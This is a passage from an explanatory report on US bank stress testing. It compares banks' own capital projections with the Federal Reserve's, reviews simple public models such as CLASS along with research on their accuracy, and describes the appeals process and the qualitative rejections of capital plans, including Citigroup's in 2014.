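| Provisions for loan losses | 95.0 / 95.6 | 51.0 / 44.2 | 12.9 / 7.9 |
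| Trading and counterparty losses | 8.9 / 10.9 | 5.4 / 4.8 | 4.4 / 3.8 |
| Losses on loans at market value, private equity and similar | 13.6 / 17.8 | 4.1 / 1.4 | 6.8 / 4.3 |
| Income before tax | −0.3 / 11.4 | 1.3 / 13.2 | 17.8 / 10.7 |
| Other comprehensive income (mainly gains on bonds) | 13.7 / 9.8 | 7.0 / −2.2 | 2.0 / 1.6 |

Citi's projection of its lowest capital ratio is 1.5 points higher than the Federal Reserve's, a difference of about $18 billion in capital. The two projections are only 0.1 points apart after nine quarters, so they mainly disagree about how far the ratio would fall along the way, which is what matters for the buffer. The Federal Reserve projects a fall of 2.9 points, which is above the buffer's 2.5 percent floor even before counting dividends, while Citi projects a fall of 1.4 points, well below the floor.

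At Morgan Stanley, the Federal Reserve projects $15 billion more revenue than the bank does and $8 billion more losses. Its projections leave the bank with more capital at the end of the test but less at the low point, because the losses come early and the income later, as at Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan Chase is the exception, projecting higher earnings than the Federal Reserve does but a minimum capital ratio 0.2 percentage points lower.

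### Do the gaps shrink over time?

Fully explaining why banks' projections differ from the Federal Reserve's would require both sets of results for every bank over many years, with the effects of changing scenarios and models removed. The evidence from individual banks is mixed.

Risk.net reported a year earlier, in *Citi leads US banks in lowballing capital hit in stress test*, that Citi, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo had projected materially stronger capital than the Federal Reserve did, with the widest gap at Citi. Citi and Morgan Stanley thus projected a milder fall than the Federal Reserve two years in a row, which suggests a lasting difference in method more than an effect of one scenario.

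Citi's and the Federal Reserve's projections of Citi's non-interest income, mostly fees and trading revenue, are now close. Citi (2023) announced that it had opened talks with the Federal Reserve to understand why the projections differed. In 2026 the Federal Reserve projected $57.1 billion and Citi projected $57.7 billion. The talks may have helped narrow the gap, but changes in Citi's business may also have contributed.

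Banks do not consistently project lower trading losses than the Federal Reserve does. In an earlier test, Goldman Sachs projected trading and counterparty losses of $3.7 billion, well above the official figure, according to Risk.net's *Softer DFAST market shock favours Goldman but confounds comparability*. In 2026, JPMorgan Chase projected higher trading losses for itself than the Federal Reserve did, while Citi and Morgan Stanley projected slightly lower ones.

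Even if the gap between the banks' projections and the Federal Reserve's narrowed steadily, the trend would be hard to interpret. Banks can learn from repeated official results and move their projections closer to the Federal Reserve's without making either set more accurate.

### Where the gaps come from

Different dividend assumptions used to be one reason banks' projections differed from the Federal Reserve's. When Wells Fargo published its results in 2020, it pointed out that the Federal Reserve had assumed no common dividends while the bank had followed a different rule. In 2026 both sides assumed no common dividends and no buybacks, so this no longer caused a difference.

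All three banks project lower loan loss rates than the Federal Reserve does. Citi's projected loan losses are $14.2 billion lower than the Federal Reserve's. *Appendix A* of the Federal Reserve's results, which gives details for each bank, makes it possible to break this gap down by loan type. Credit cards account for more than half of the loan losses the Federal Reserve projects for Citi but only $0.8 billion of the gap. Business loans account for $3.5 billion of the gap, and "other loans", a mixed category that includes lending abroad and to financial firms, account for $6 billion. On commercial property loans, the Federal Reserve projects a loss rate of 10.9 percent and Citi projects 3.2 percent.

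Banks rely heavily on their own loss records, while the Federal Reserve estimates common relationships from many banks' data. A bank's own record is the better guide if it has chosen its borrowers well, but the industry's record is better if the bank just hasn't been through a bad property market with its current borrowers. The two sides agree on card losses, probably because these are frequent enough to give both plenty of data.

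A lower loss rate doesn't always mean a milder projection. JPMorgan Chase projects $70 billion of loan losses but $96 billion of provisions, so it would add about $25 billion to its allowance. The Federal Reserve's loss rate, applied to the same average balances, would give losses of about $94 billion and add almost nothing to the allowance. Both projections reduce capital by nearly the same amount, but they differ on whether the loans default within the nine quarters or the bank reserves for later defaults.

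**Income and costs.** The Federal Reserve projects $11.6 billion more net interest income for Citi than the bank does, but also $12.5 billion more costs, so their PPNR projections are close. Cost projections can differ because managers expect to cut expenses in a crisis. JPMorganChase, for example, uses guidelines for cutting expenses under severe stress, while a statistical model includes cuts only to the extent that they appear in past data.

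Morgan Stanley's business units, by contrast, project less revenue than the Federal Reserve does. About four-fifths of the bank's projected revenue is non-interest income, much of which shrinks when markets fall. The Federal Reserve's equations carry recent earnings forward, which is a likely reason its projection is higher.

Some differences come only from where a bank reports an item. JPMorgan Chase has agreements with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to share losses on loans from First Republic, a failed bank it took over in 2023. It counts the benefit as revenue, so if a covered loan lost $10 million and the agency paid $8 million, JPMorgan's results would show a $10 million loan loss and $8 million of revenue. Comparing loan losses alone would overstate its net loss.

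A model that omits a bank's hedges can project too much or too little capital. If a bank owns bonds that gain $500 million when interest rates fall and hedges that lose $400 million, a model that includes only the bonds adds $500 million to capital instead of $100 million. Omitting credit hedges makes projected capital too low, because those hedges would have gained value.

JPMorgan Chase (2024) said publicly that the Federal Reserve's projected gain in the bank's other comprehensive income "appears to be too large", and that correcting it would make stress losses modestly higher. Two years later, the Federal Reserve's projected gain was still $3.9 billion above the bank's. The gap at Citi is $9.2 billion, perhaps partly because the two sides count different things. Citi includes currency effects on its foreign businesses and changes in its pension plans, while the Federal Reserve describes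 its figure mainly in terms of gains on bonds.

One source of the difference is the balance sheet each projection assumes. The Federal Reserve holds JPMorgan Chase's balance sheet steady, but the bank projects that its risk-weighted assets would grow from $1,982 billion to $2,089 billion. It ends with $300 billion of CET1 capital, a ratio of 14.4 percent. If its risk-weighted assets did not grow, the same capital would give a ratio of 15.1 percent, close to the Federal Reserve's 15.0 percent. Morgan Stanley also projects growth in its risk-weighted assets, of about 3 percent. Citi's risk-weighted assets end at $1,184 billion in both its own projection and the Federal Reserve's, so balance sheet assumptions explain none of its gap.

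A US bank can't lower its buffer by projecting small losses, so it has less reason to make its models optimistic than the European banks whose model changes Niepmann and Stebunovs studied. It still has some reason, because investors read the results and a bank that plans to contest its buffer would not want its own figures to support the official ones. JPMorgan Chase's harsher projection and its 2024 statement are evidence against a general habit of optimism, but JPMorgan is only one bank, and it could be candid at little risk because it had about $54 billion more capital than required in 2024.

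### What a gap proves

When a bank's projection differs from the Federal Reserve's, at least one of them is wrong for the scenario, but the gap doesn't show which. Nobody will learn whether commercial property loans at Citi would have lost 3 or 11 percent in that hypothetical recession. JPMorganChase and Citi both warn readers that they may be unable to explain why their projections differ from the Federal Reserve's.

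Agreement between the projections doesn't prove much either. Citi's and the Federal Reserve's revenue totals match because large differences cancel, and those differences might not cancel in another scenario. For example, if interest rates rose instead of falling, the two models' projections of interest income could diverge while the cost projections stayed the same.

Gaps between a bank's projections and the Federal Reserve's are most useful for showing supervisors what to investigate. A supervisor can ask Citi for data on the property loans behind its 3.2 percent projection, check how those loans differ from other banks' and see whether borrowers with similar debts and rents defaulted in the past. If the loans are unusually safe because of characteristics that the official model ignores, the model needs another variable. If they look ordinary, Citi needs to justify its projection.

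### Are the supervisory models too coarse?

Banks argue that a single model for all banks misses the differences between them. Morgan Stanley's business lending is the most striking example in 2026. The Federal Reserve projects a loss rate of 48.5 percent, while the bank projects 16.7 percent. On the balances implied by the bank's figures, those rates produce losses of about $7.3 billion and $2.5 billion. The difference, before tax, is roughly 0.9 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, about as large as the entire gap between the two projections of its lowest capital ratio.

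However, the bank's 16.7 percent is far above the 9 percent average for the 32 banks, so the portfolio is unusual under the bank's model too. Large unused credit lines could explain part of both figures. If so, the dispute is over how much borrowers would draw before defaulting, which is a narrower question than whether nearly half the loans would go bad.

Banks also object to models that count losses from their past. In a comment letter on the 2025 proposals, Bank of America argues that the models should exclude legacy losses and losses from businesses a bank has left, especially when the misconduct took place at another company before the bank acquired it and the business has since closed. The argument has some force, because a closed mortgage lender can't mis-sell more mortgages. But most big settlements concern something a bank has since stopped doing. A model that dropped them all would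 project no large legal costs, even though the next one will probably come from a business that looks harmless today.

Supervisors reply that common models keep results comparable and leave no room for a bank's optimism about itself. The Federal Reserve has instead made limited adjustments that apply to all banks. Since 2025 these have covered:

- expenses that are unlikely to recur;
- businesses a bank has sold;
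- synthetic securitizations, in which investors agree to bear part of the losses on a pool of loans that stays with the bank;
- "portfolio layer" hedges, which protect part of a pool of fixed-rate assets against changes in interest rates.

By making these adjustments, the Federal Reserve accepted part of the banks' argument, since each one corrects for something the models had treated too crudely. Banks are still pressing for more changes. In January 2026, twelve Morgan Stanley representatives met staff from across the Federal Reserve System to give their views on the proposals, including the new revenue models, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The revenue models matter a lot to the bank because the current ones produce a figure $15 billion higher than its own projection.

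### Asking the Federal Reserve to reconsider

A bank that thinks its buffer is wrong can ask the Federal Reserve's governors to reconsider it. Under the rules that applied in 2024 and 2025, the bank had 15 days after receiving the preliminary figure to file a request explaining in detail why the governors should change it, and it could ask for an informal hearing. The governors then had 30 days to respond, counted from the hearing if there was one. They were reviewing their own staff's projections, with no outside reviewer at this stage.

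Goldman Sachs used the process in 2024, after its preliminary buffer was set at 6.4 percent. The Federal Reserve accepted that some of the bank's past expenses were non-recurring and cut the buffer to 6.2 percent. One-off expenses matter because the income equations carry them forward. With the persistence of 0.8 used in the earlier example, a single $500 million expense in the last quarter before the test would reduce projected income by about $1.7 billion over nine quarters.

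The correction Goldman Sachs won on appeal lowered its capital buffer by 0.2 percentage points, or roughly $1.4 billion. In the following year's test, a new scenario and revised models lowered the buffer by another 2.8 points, to 3.4 percent. Goldman Sachs (2026) expects to keep that buffer until 30 September 2027.

Morgan Stanley was still seeking reconsideration of its capital buffer when the Federal Reserve finalized the other large banks' requirements on 29 August 2025, according to Reuters' *Fed Announces New Capital Levels for Large Banks, Morgan Stanley Appealing Result*. On 30 September, one day before the new buffers took effect, the Fed reduced the bank's buffer from 5.1 to 4.3 percent. That cut was four times the size of Goldman Sachs's and freed about $4.4 billion of capital. An error that large in a preliminary figure supports the banks' complaint that the official models can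 misjudge an individual firm.

Like public comment, though, the appeals process mostly corrects errors that make the test too harsh. Suppose ten banks should each have a buffer of 4 percent, and the models set it half a point too high for five of them and half a point too low for the other five, so the average is right. If the first five appeal and win, their buffers drop to 4 percent, the others stay at 3.5 percent, and the average falls to 3.75 percent. Each decision would be correct, but together they would leave the banking system with too little capital. JPMorgan Chase's 2024 statement shows that a bank will sometimes point out an error that benefits it, but no bank has a financial reason to request a higher buffer.

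## Simple public models as a check on the official test

Banks that dispute the official projections have money at stake, but outsiders with no such stake can make their own projections from the public accounts that US banks and their holding companies file every quarter. These filings show how much credit card debt a bank holds and how much it has written off, but nothing about individual borrowers.

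Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York built a simple public model called CLASS (Capital and Loss Assessment under Stress Scenarios). *Assessing Financial Stability* (Hirtle, Kovner and colleagues, 2014) describes the model and lists all its coefficients. CLASS covers the 200 largest US banking firms individually, treats the rest as a single firm, and projects a scenario in a couple of minutes. *A Top-Down Approach to Stress-testing Banks* (Kapinos and Mitnik, 2015), a paper for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposes another model of this kind.

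### Projecting losses with one equation

CLASS has 22 equations. Fifteen project write-offs on different types of loan, six project parts of pre-provision net revenue (PPNR), and one projects gains and losses on securities. Most have the same form as the Federal Reserve's income equations. For credit cards, with all rates expressed per year, the equation is:

loss rate = 0.721 + 0.856 × last quarter's loss rate + 0.359 × change in unemployment

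If unemployment doesn't change, the loss rate moves toward 5 percent a year, close to its historical average. If unemployment rises by one percentage point in a quarter (a yearly pace of four points), the loss rate rises by 1.4 points.

This is enough for a rough check of the 2026 test. Suppose a bank's card losses start at 4 percent a year, and unemployment rises by the 2026 scenario's 5.5 points, evenly over five quarters, and then stays there. The yearly loss rate peaks at 10.5 percent, and over nine quarters the bank loses about 19 percent of its card balances. The loss is 20 percent if the rise takes three quarters and 17 percent if it takes nine. The Federal Reserve's average was 17.1 percent. The coefficients come from data that end in 2013, so the match is partly luck, but an official figure of 8 or 35 percent would have needed an explanation.

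The mortgage equations treat rising and falling house prices differently, because a borrower whose house is worth more than the loan can sell it instead of defaulting. In the equation for first mortgages, a 10 percent fall in prices over a year adds about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly loss rate each quarter, while a 10 percent rise subtracts less than 0.02.

### From losses to a capital ratio

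CLASS multiplies each projected rate by the bank's balances to get dollar amounts. It then applies rules for taxes, loan loss reserves, dividends and growth. Suppose the hypothetical bank, with $130 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, earns $4 billion before loan losses in one quarter and sets aside $8 billion for them. It loses $4 billion before tax, or $2.6 billion after tax at the 35 percent rate of the time.

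The model assumes banks are slow to cut dividends. Each quarter the dividend moves a tenth of the way toward 45 percent of net income. If the bank paid $2 billion last quarter, it still pays $1.7 billion this quarter, which brings its capital down to $125.7 billion. The model also assumes assets grow by 1.25 percent a quarter, which takes risk-weighted assets to $1,012.5 billion. The capital ratio falls from 13.0 to 12.4 percent, and the loss accounts for less than half of the drop.

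The growth rule has a large effect on the projected capital ratio. Hirtle and colleagues found that the banking industry's ratio after nine quarters would be around 13 percent if assets shrank by 1.25 percent a quarter, but only 9 percent if they grew by 2.5 percent. That gap is larger than the fall from 11.9 to 10.1 percent that they projected when they put the industry of late 2013 through a repeat of the 2007–09 crisis with the standard growth rule. An outsider who compares a public model with the official one therefore has to match these assumptions first, or the comparison will mostly measure the difference in assumptions.

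### CLASS against the official test and the crisis

Hirtle and colleagues ran the Federal Reserve's severely adverse scenario for 2014 through CLASS for the 30 banks in that year's test. The last column of the table gives the R², which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the differences between banks that the CLASS and official results have in common.

| | CLASS | Official test | R² across banks |
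|---|---|---|---|
| PPNR after trading losses, share of assets | 1.97% | 1.57% | 0.87 |
| Provisions for loan losses, share of assets | 1.99% | 2.88% | 0.66 |
| Income before tax, share of assets | −0.05% | −1.57% | 0.34 |
| Change in the common equity capital ratio | −1.77 points | −3.63 points | 0.09 |

The simple model and the official test agree well on which banks earn most and fairly well on which need the largest provisions. They hardly agree on whose capital ratio falls furthest, which is the result that matters to a bank. The change in capital is what remains after large gains and losses partly cancel, so small disagreements about each component become large ones about the total. The official test also included a separate market shock and unrealized losses on some securities, and it used different rules for growth and dividends.

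CLASS projected half the fall in capital that the official test did. CLASS leaves out some of the losses, and its developers advise against using it to measure the absolute level of a shortfall, so the gap doesn't show that the official test was too harsh.

CLASS can be checked against actual losses in the crisis. Starting from banks' accounts in mid-2007 and using the economy's actual path, it projected write-offs of 1.93 percent of loans a year, and banks wrote off 1.99 percent. It projected that the capital ratio would fall by 1.1 percentage points by the end of 2008, and the ratio fell by 1.8. The match on write-offs is less impressive than it looks, because the equations were estimated on data that included the crisis. The comparison also covers only the 164 of the 200 firms that were still filing accounts at the end of 2008, so it leaves out banks that had failed by then.

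In the same exercise, CLASS is much worse at ranking individual banks. The R² between projected and actual write-off rates is 0.67 when large banks are weighted more heavily, but only 0.12 when all banks are weighted equally. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that CLASS can distinguish construction loans from Treasury bonds but not good construction loans from bad ones, a limitation that matters most for small banks that concentrate on one type of lending or one region.

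CLASS looks more useful for tracking the whole industry over time. The researchers kept the crisis scenario and the equations fixed and updated only the banks' accounts, quarter by quarter from 2002. They added up how much capital banks would need to stay above 8 percent. This total grew from $113 billion in early 2004 to $206 billion in early 2007, while bank assets grew by only a third. It peaked at $540 billion at the end of 2008. Over the same years before the crisis, the cost of insuring large banks' debt against default was low and falling.

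Equations estimated only on the data available at each date show a similar rise, from $82 billion to $163 billion. But the scenario still relies on hindsight, because a researcher in 2004 would have had to think of a housing collapse on the scale of 2007–09 to get this warning.

### How uncertain the projections are

CLASS projects a single path for each bank with no margin of error. It estimates its 22 equations separately, so it doesn't measure how their errors move together. GAO found much the same gap in the official models in 2016.

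Guerrieri and Welch (2012), in *Can Macro Variables Used in Stress Testing Forecast the Performance of Banks?*, measured how much economic variables improve forecasts of bank performance. Using combined data for the 25 largest US bank holding companies, they averaged the forecasts of several simple regressions, each with one variable such as unemployment or house prices, and compared the result with a forecast of no change. The variables helped most with loan write-offs and only a little with interest margins and capital. For PPNR, even the best combination failed to beat the no-change forecast at every horizon.

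They then ran the 2012 baseline and stress scenarios. For most of the nine quarters, the stress projection for every measure stayed within the margin of error around the baseline projection. An outsider using these models could not say with confidence that banks would do worse in the severe recession than in a normal economy. One projection showed the capital ratio rising in the recession, as it had in each of the three recessions in the data. Banks probably rebuilt their capital or cut back their lending in those recessions. This is a reason to project income and losses separately under a fixed rule for growth, as CLASS and the official test do.

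Kupiec (2020), in *Statistical Challenges of Stress Test Financial Stability Assessments*, also found that the links between US banks' performance and the usual scenario variables were "weak at best". Both studies use public data, so neither shows how well the official models perform with loan-level records. More detail about borrowers should improve projections of loan losses, but it helps less with fees and operating costs.

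Covas, Rump and Zakrajšek (2013), in *Stress-Testing U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, project a range of outcomes for each bank instead of one path. An ordinary regression estimates how fast losses fade on average. They use quantile regression to estimate this separately for good and bad surprises, and find that losses fade more slowly after bad ones. Suppose a bank's loss rate jumps three percentage points above normal. If about 85% of the excess carries over each quarter, as is usual, the rate is still 1.6 points above normal a year later. If a bad shock raises that share to 100%, the rate is still three points above normal, and another bad quarter adds to it.

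Simulating many sequences of good and bad quarters gives a probability for each level of capital. Two banks might both have an average projected capital ratio of 8 percent at the low point, while one falls below the minimum in 1 simulation out of 100 and the other in 15. A test that reports only the averages would show the same result for both.

Banks' actual write-offs in 2007–09 fell within the ranges from the quantile method, but often outside those from the ordinary regression, which substantially underestimated losses on real estate loans. For the 2012 stress scenario, the quantile method also gave considerably larger capital shortfalls at almost every bank. Covas and colleagues left out the crisis data when they estimated the equations for this comparison, but they chose the method knowing what had happened, so it may do less well in the next crisis. Even so, a mild result from a simple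 model like CLASS gives only weak reassurance.

### Last year's result as a forecast

An outsider can also forecast the official test without any model of banks, by repeating last year's results. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the published loan loss projections for the 18 banks that took every test from 2012 to 2014. When they matched dollar losses by bank and loan type, the correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

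Much of this is size, because a bank with ten times the loans will have larger losses in any year. Loss rates remove that effect, and their correlations are lower but rose for every loan type:

| Loss rates on | 2012 to 2013 | 2013 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Business loans | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
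| Other consumer loans | 0.80 | 0.99 |

They also compared the two stress scenarios in the 2014 test. Almost every bank's losses in the harsher scenario were its losses in the milder one scaled up, typically by 10 to 30 percent for each loan type plus a small constant, with an average R² of 0.96. Each scenario consisted of 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have affected different banks in very different ways. In practice, the second scenario added very little information about which banks or loans were vulnerable.

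The stock market's response is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The day after the 2014 results, banks with higher projected loss rates did not have significantly lower stock returns than others, after adjusting for the overall market. But the Federal Reserve announced its decisions on banks' capital plans at the same time, including its rejection of Citigroup's, so the effect of the loss figures is hard to isolate.

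Predictable results can be a good sign, since projected losses should change slowly when banks' loans do, and they help banks plan their capital. But Glasserman and Tangirala worry that banks will use the predictability to move into risks that the test treats leniently, which would improve the published results without making the banks safer. In 2013 Til Schuermann, a former New York Fed official, warned that banks were trying to mimic the Federal Reserve's results rather than trace their own risks, according to the International Business Times. Glasserman and Tangirala propose using many more scenarios, making them differ in kind and not just in severity, and modeling how trouble spreads between banks. The second market shock in the September 2026 rules is a step toward more varied scenarios, but only for trading books.

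Their evidence stops in 2014 and covers losses, not capital requirements. Goldman Sachs's buffer fell by 2.8 percentage points in one year, so stable loan losses don't guarantee a stable requirement.

### What a simple benchmark can catch

Simple models are most useful for detecting when the official results change but the banks haven't. Suppose that for several years the official test projects about twice the fall in capital that CLASS does, as in 2014. Then one year, with the same scenario and the same banks in both, the two projections are equal. A change in the banks' condition is an unlikely explanation because it would have affected both projections, so an outsider should look for a change in the official models or data. An outsider could also use a simple model to check the small 1.6-point fall in 2026. Running the 2026 banks through the 2025 scenario, and the 2025 banks through the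 2026 scenario, would help estimate how much of the change between the two years came from the banks and how much from the scenario.

Public models also cover banks that the official test leaves out. *Assessing the Resiliency of Non-DFAST Banks to a Financial Shock*, a Federal Reserve research note by Kiernan and Vojtech (2020), applied a stress to banks of all sizes outside the annual test.

Agreement between the two kinds of model is less informative where they work the same way. CLASS carries 90 percent of an unusually high quarter's fee income into the next quarter's projection, much as the official equations do. If the strong earnings of 2025 were a poor guide to a recession, both models would be wrong in the same way. Hirtle and colleagues occasionally correct for one-off items by hand, but someone first has to recognize them as one-offs.

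A simple model can't settle a dispute about one bank's unusual loans. It would project the same loss for the two mortgage lenders described earlier, because their totals match even though their loans differ. CLASS does start from each bank's own recent loss rate, but that rate reflects bad loans only after they have begun to fail. CLASS also couldn't show whether Morgan Stanley's business loans would lose 48.5 percent or 16.7 percent, because it applies the same industry-wide equation to every bank's business loans.

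Pooling data from different banks can also cause errors in a much more detailed model. Glasserman and Li (2022) argue in *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* that pooling treats banks equally but can distort the results. Suppose one bank's mortgages lose 2 percent when the loan is 60 percent of the house's value and 4 percent when it is 80 percent. A more careful lender loses 1 percent at 80 percent and 3 percent at 100 percent. At both banks, lending 20 points more against the house adds 2 points of loss. A regression on all four figures estimates that it adds only half a point, because the more careful bank lends more against each house. The pooled model would then underestimate the extra losses at any bank that loosened its lending standards.

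## Rejecting capital plans for weak risk management

A model that pools data from many banks can miss a bank that has loosened its lending standards, but examiners may find out by questioning the bank's managers. Until 2021, the Federal Reserve could act on such findings in CCAR, its yearly review of capital plans. It could reject a plan if the projected capital ratios were too low. It could also reject the plan of a bank with plenty of capital if it judged that the bank planned its capital badly.

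### Two grounds for an objection

The first ground for objection was quantitative, and applied when a bank with its planned payouts would fall below a minimum capital ratio under stress. A bank that fell short in the preliminary figures could submit a smaller payout. In 2014, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs each missed at least one minimum with their original plans, cut their planned payouts and passed. Zions, a regional bank, was projected to fall to 4.4 percent on a measure similar to the CET1 ratio, below the 5 percent minimum. It did not cut its planned payouts, and the Federal Reserve objected to its plan.

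The second ground was qualitative, and a bank with bad planning could not resolve it by cutting its dividend. The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan Rule* (2019) lists three reasons for a qualitative objection: the bank had not fixed serious supervisory problems, the assumptions and analysis behind its plan were unreasonable, or its planning process or payouts were unsafe or illegal.

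The Federal Reserve's *Qualitative Assessment Framework, Process, and Summary of Results* (2018) describes how staff reached this judgment. Supervisors spent three months reviewing the banks' plans. One team knew a single bank well, while other teams compared the same practice across many banks. They rated each bank in six areas: governance, risk management, internal controls, capital policy, scenario design and projection methods. A committee of senior staff checked the ratings for consistency, and the governors made the final decision.

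Reviewers had found problems such as these:

- Managers learned shortly before filing that lending standards had weakened in the bank's most important portfolios and that its reserves were too low. The plan did not properly account for this, and the directors approved it.
- A bank added up its losses largely by hand and made fundamental errors, so its directors decided on payouts using wrong figures.
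- A bank based its stress scenario on the 2007–09 crisis although its business had changed since, and the scenario put little stress on it.

None of these problems led to an objection by itself. Banks that failed generally had several.

After an objection, a bank could not pay dividends or buy back shares without the Federal Reserve's written permission, but the Federal Reserve usually let payouts continue at the previous year's level. A bank that had paid out $1 billion and planned to pay $4 billion would have to keep the other $3 billion. Banks also had to fix the problems and submit a new plan. For less serious weaknesses, the Federal Reserve could approve a plan on condition that the bank filed an improved one within months, and the planned payouts went ahead in the meantime.

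### Citigroup in 2014

The Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan in 2014, even though the bank's capital ratio would have fallen to 6.5 percent in that year's stress test, well above the 5 percent minimum. It approved the plans of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, whose ratios were all lower than Citigroup's, even after two of them had cut their payouts.

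The Federal Reserve gave two reasons for rejecting Citigroup's capital plan (Federal Reserve, 2014). Citigroup could not adequately project its revenue and losses under stress for material parts of its global operations, and its own scenarios did not cover the full range of its business. A bank that lends heavily in Latin America, for example, needs a scenario in which those economies do badly and a method for estimating its losses there.

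Supervisors had already told Citigroup about some of the weaknesses, and the bank had not done enough to fix them. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that Citigroup had made considerable progress in risk management and that no single deficiency was serious enough to justify objecting to its capital plan. But it decided that the deficiencies together made the planning process unreliable, partly because it expected more of the largest and most complex banks.

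Erik Oja, an analyst at S&P Capital IQ, called the decision a "huge" surprise, according to Banking Exchange's *CCAR results surprise analysts*. He thought a $400 million loss that Citigroup had recently uncovered at a Mexican subsidiary had hurt the bank, but he had not expected it to lead to a rejection. The Federal Reserve did not mention the loss in its published reasons.

Citigroup originally had until 26 June to file a new plan. It and three other rejected banks asked for more time, and the Federal Reserve (2014) gave them until 5 January 2015, when the next year's plans were due anyway. Citigroup thus had nine months to work on its projections and scenarios, but none of the four banks could increase payouts to shareholders until the Federal Reserve approved its new plan.

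Citigroup passed in March 2015, when the governors rejected two of 31 plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2015* (2015). It passed again in 2016. Outsiders can't easily tell which improvements persuaded the examiners, because their feedback to banks is confidential. RBS (2014), the British owner of another bank whose plan was rejected, said the Federal Reserve did not allow banks to disclose even the reasons for an objection.

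### The other objections

In 2013 the Federal Reserve rejected the capital plans of Ally and BB&T and found weaknesses at JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, according to American Banker's *Fed Rejects Capital Plans of Citi, Four Others*. The table lists the rejections from 2014 to 2018. The ratios are the lowest projected common equity ratios in the severely adverse scenario, except where noted.

| Year | Bank | Lowest ratio | What the Federal Reserve criticized |
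|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Citigroup | 6.5% | Projections for global operations, scenarios |
| 2014 | HSBC North America | 6.6% | Governance, controls, projections |
| 2014 | RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Governance, controls, projections |
| 2014 | Santander Holdings USA | 7.9% | Nearly every part of its planning |
| 2014 | Zions | 4.4% | Capital ratio only |
| 2015 | Deutsche Bank Trust | 28.6% | Risk measurement, projections, controls |
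| 2015 | Santander Holdings USA | Above the minimum | Widespread weaknesses, including governance and data systems |
| 2016 | Deutsche Bank Trust | 30.1% | Risk measurement, stress testing, data systems |
| 2016 | Santander Holdings USA | 11.9% | Risk management, stress testing, controls |
| 2018 | DB USA (Deutsche Bank) | 13.3% (milder scenario) | Risk management, data, projection methods |

The 2015 reasons come from American Banker's *Risk Controls at Santander, Deutsche Fall Short in Fed's Eyes*, and Deutsche Bank Trust's 2015 ratio comes from Deutsche Bank (2015). The 2016 entries come from the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2016* (2016), and DB USA's ratio comes from the Federal Reserve's *CCAR 2018* (2018).

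Nine of the ten rejections were qualitative, and eight of those nine involved American units of foreign banks. HSBC, RBS Citizens and Santander were new to the review in 2014, as Deutsche Bank Trust was in 2015. Foreign banks may have run their American units on group-wide systems that could not produce the detail US supervisors wanted. Newcomers may also have needed a year or two to learn what the examiners expected.

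Some of the largest American banks received conditional approvals. In 2015, Bank of America had to correct its loss and revenue models and internal controls, according to MarketWatch's *Bank Of America Will Have To Resubmit Capital Plan To Fed* (2015). In 2016, Morgan Stanley had to improve scenarios that did not reflect its own vulnerabilities.

### Did the judgments find what the numbers missed?

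The quantitative and qualitative assessments picked out different banks. In 2014, only Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Zions had a capital ratio below a minimum, and none of them received a qualitative objection. The Federal Reserve found no critical weakness in Zions' planning. The four banks that failed for their planning all had enough capital. In 2016, Santander's ratio would have fallen only from 12.0 to 11.9 percent, so the quantitative test did not reveal a problem.

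The findings also mattered for the accuracy of the stress test results, because the Federal Reserve's models use data that the banks supply. During the financial crisis, some banks could not add up what their major trading partners owed them or say where their collateral was. A supervisory model that relied on such a bank's reports would give wrong results even if its equations were good. One commenter on the 2018 proposal to change the review argued for keeping the qualitative objection because it protected the integrity of the data.

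The numerical test can also leave out part of a bank's US business, as it did with Deutsche Bank. In 2015 and 2016 it covered only Deutsche Bank Trust, a unit with less than 5 percent of the group's assets, whose CET1 ratio before stress was 34.1 percent in the 2016 test. The 2018 test was the first public one of the bank's combined US business, according to Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank U.S. Unit Fails Stress Test as Controls Cited*, and the ratio before stress was 16.5 percent. The weaknesses in data and risk management that examiners found in 2016 appeared again in the larger unit.

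It is less clear whether the judgments predicted which banks would lose money. There has been no recession with heavy loan losses to show whether the rejected banks would have done worse than the others. Supervisors had also put Deutsche Bank's US arm on a confidential list of troubled lenders in 2017, but that was another of their own opinions, not an independent check. Some of the criticisms were about a bank's documents, such as a capital policy that lacked detail, and a bank could improve those without taking less risk.

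The Federal Reserve treated some findings as separate from the projections. For example, it said Morgan Stanley's weaknesses in 2016 did not undermine the quantitative results of the bank's test.

### Vague criteria and no outside review

Banks complained that they could not tell in advance what would make them fail. Tracy's *Why Did U.S. Units of Deutsche Bank, Banco Santander Fail* reported in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had given few specifics about the two rejections and described its criteria only in general terms. In 2016, GAO also warned that incomplete disclosure made it harder to hold the Federal Reserve accountable, and criticized the Federal Reserve for not regularly updating its guidance on what it expected, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve not object on qualitative grounds without explaining its reasons more fully,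 according to American Banker's *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes*.

The Federal Reserve published its criteria in a long paper on capital planning in 2013 and in more guidance in December 2015. But banks had no rule for how many weaknesses, and how serious, would make a plan fail. The Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan for a combination of weaknesses. A precise rule would have been easier to apply consistently, but banks could have worked to satisfy the rule instead of managing their risks.

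The governors decided on the recommendation of their own supervision staff, and the process the Federal Reserve described included no outside reviewer. Outsiders could not easily dispute the judgment because the evidence was confidential, whereas they could at least roughly estimate a projected capital ratio from public accounts. The banks' later lawsuit challenged the unpublished models.

### What the threat changed

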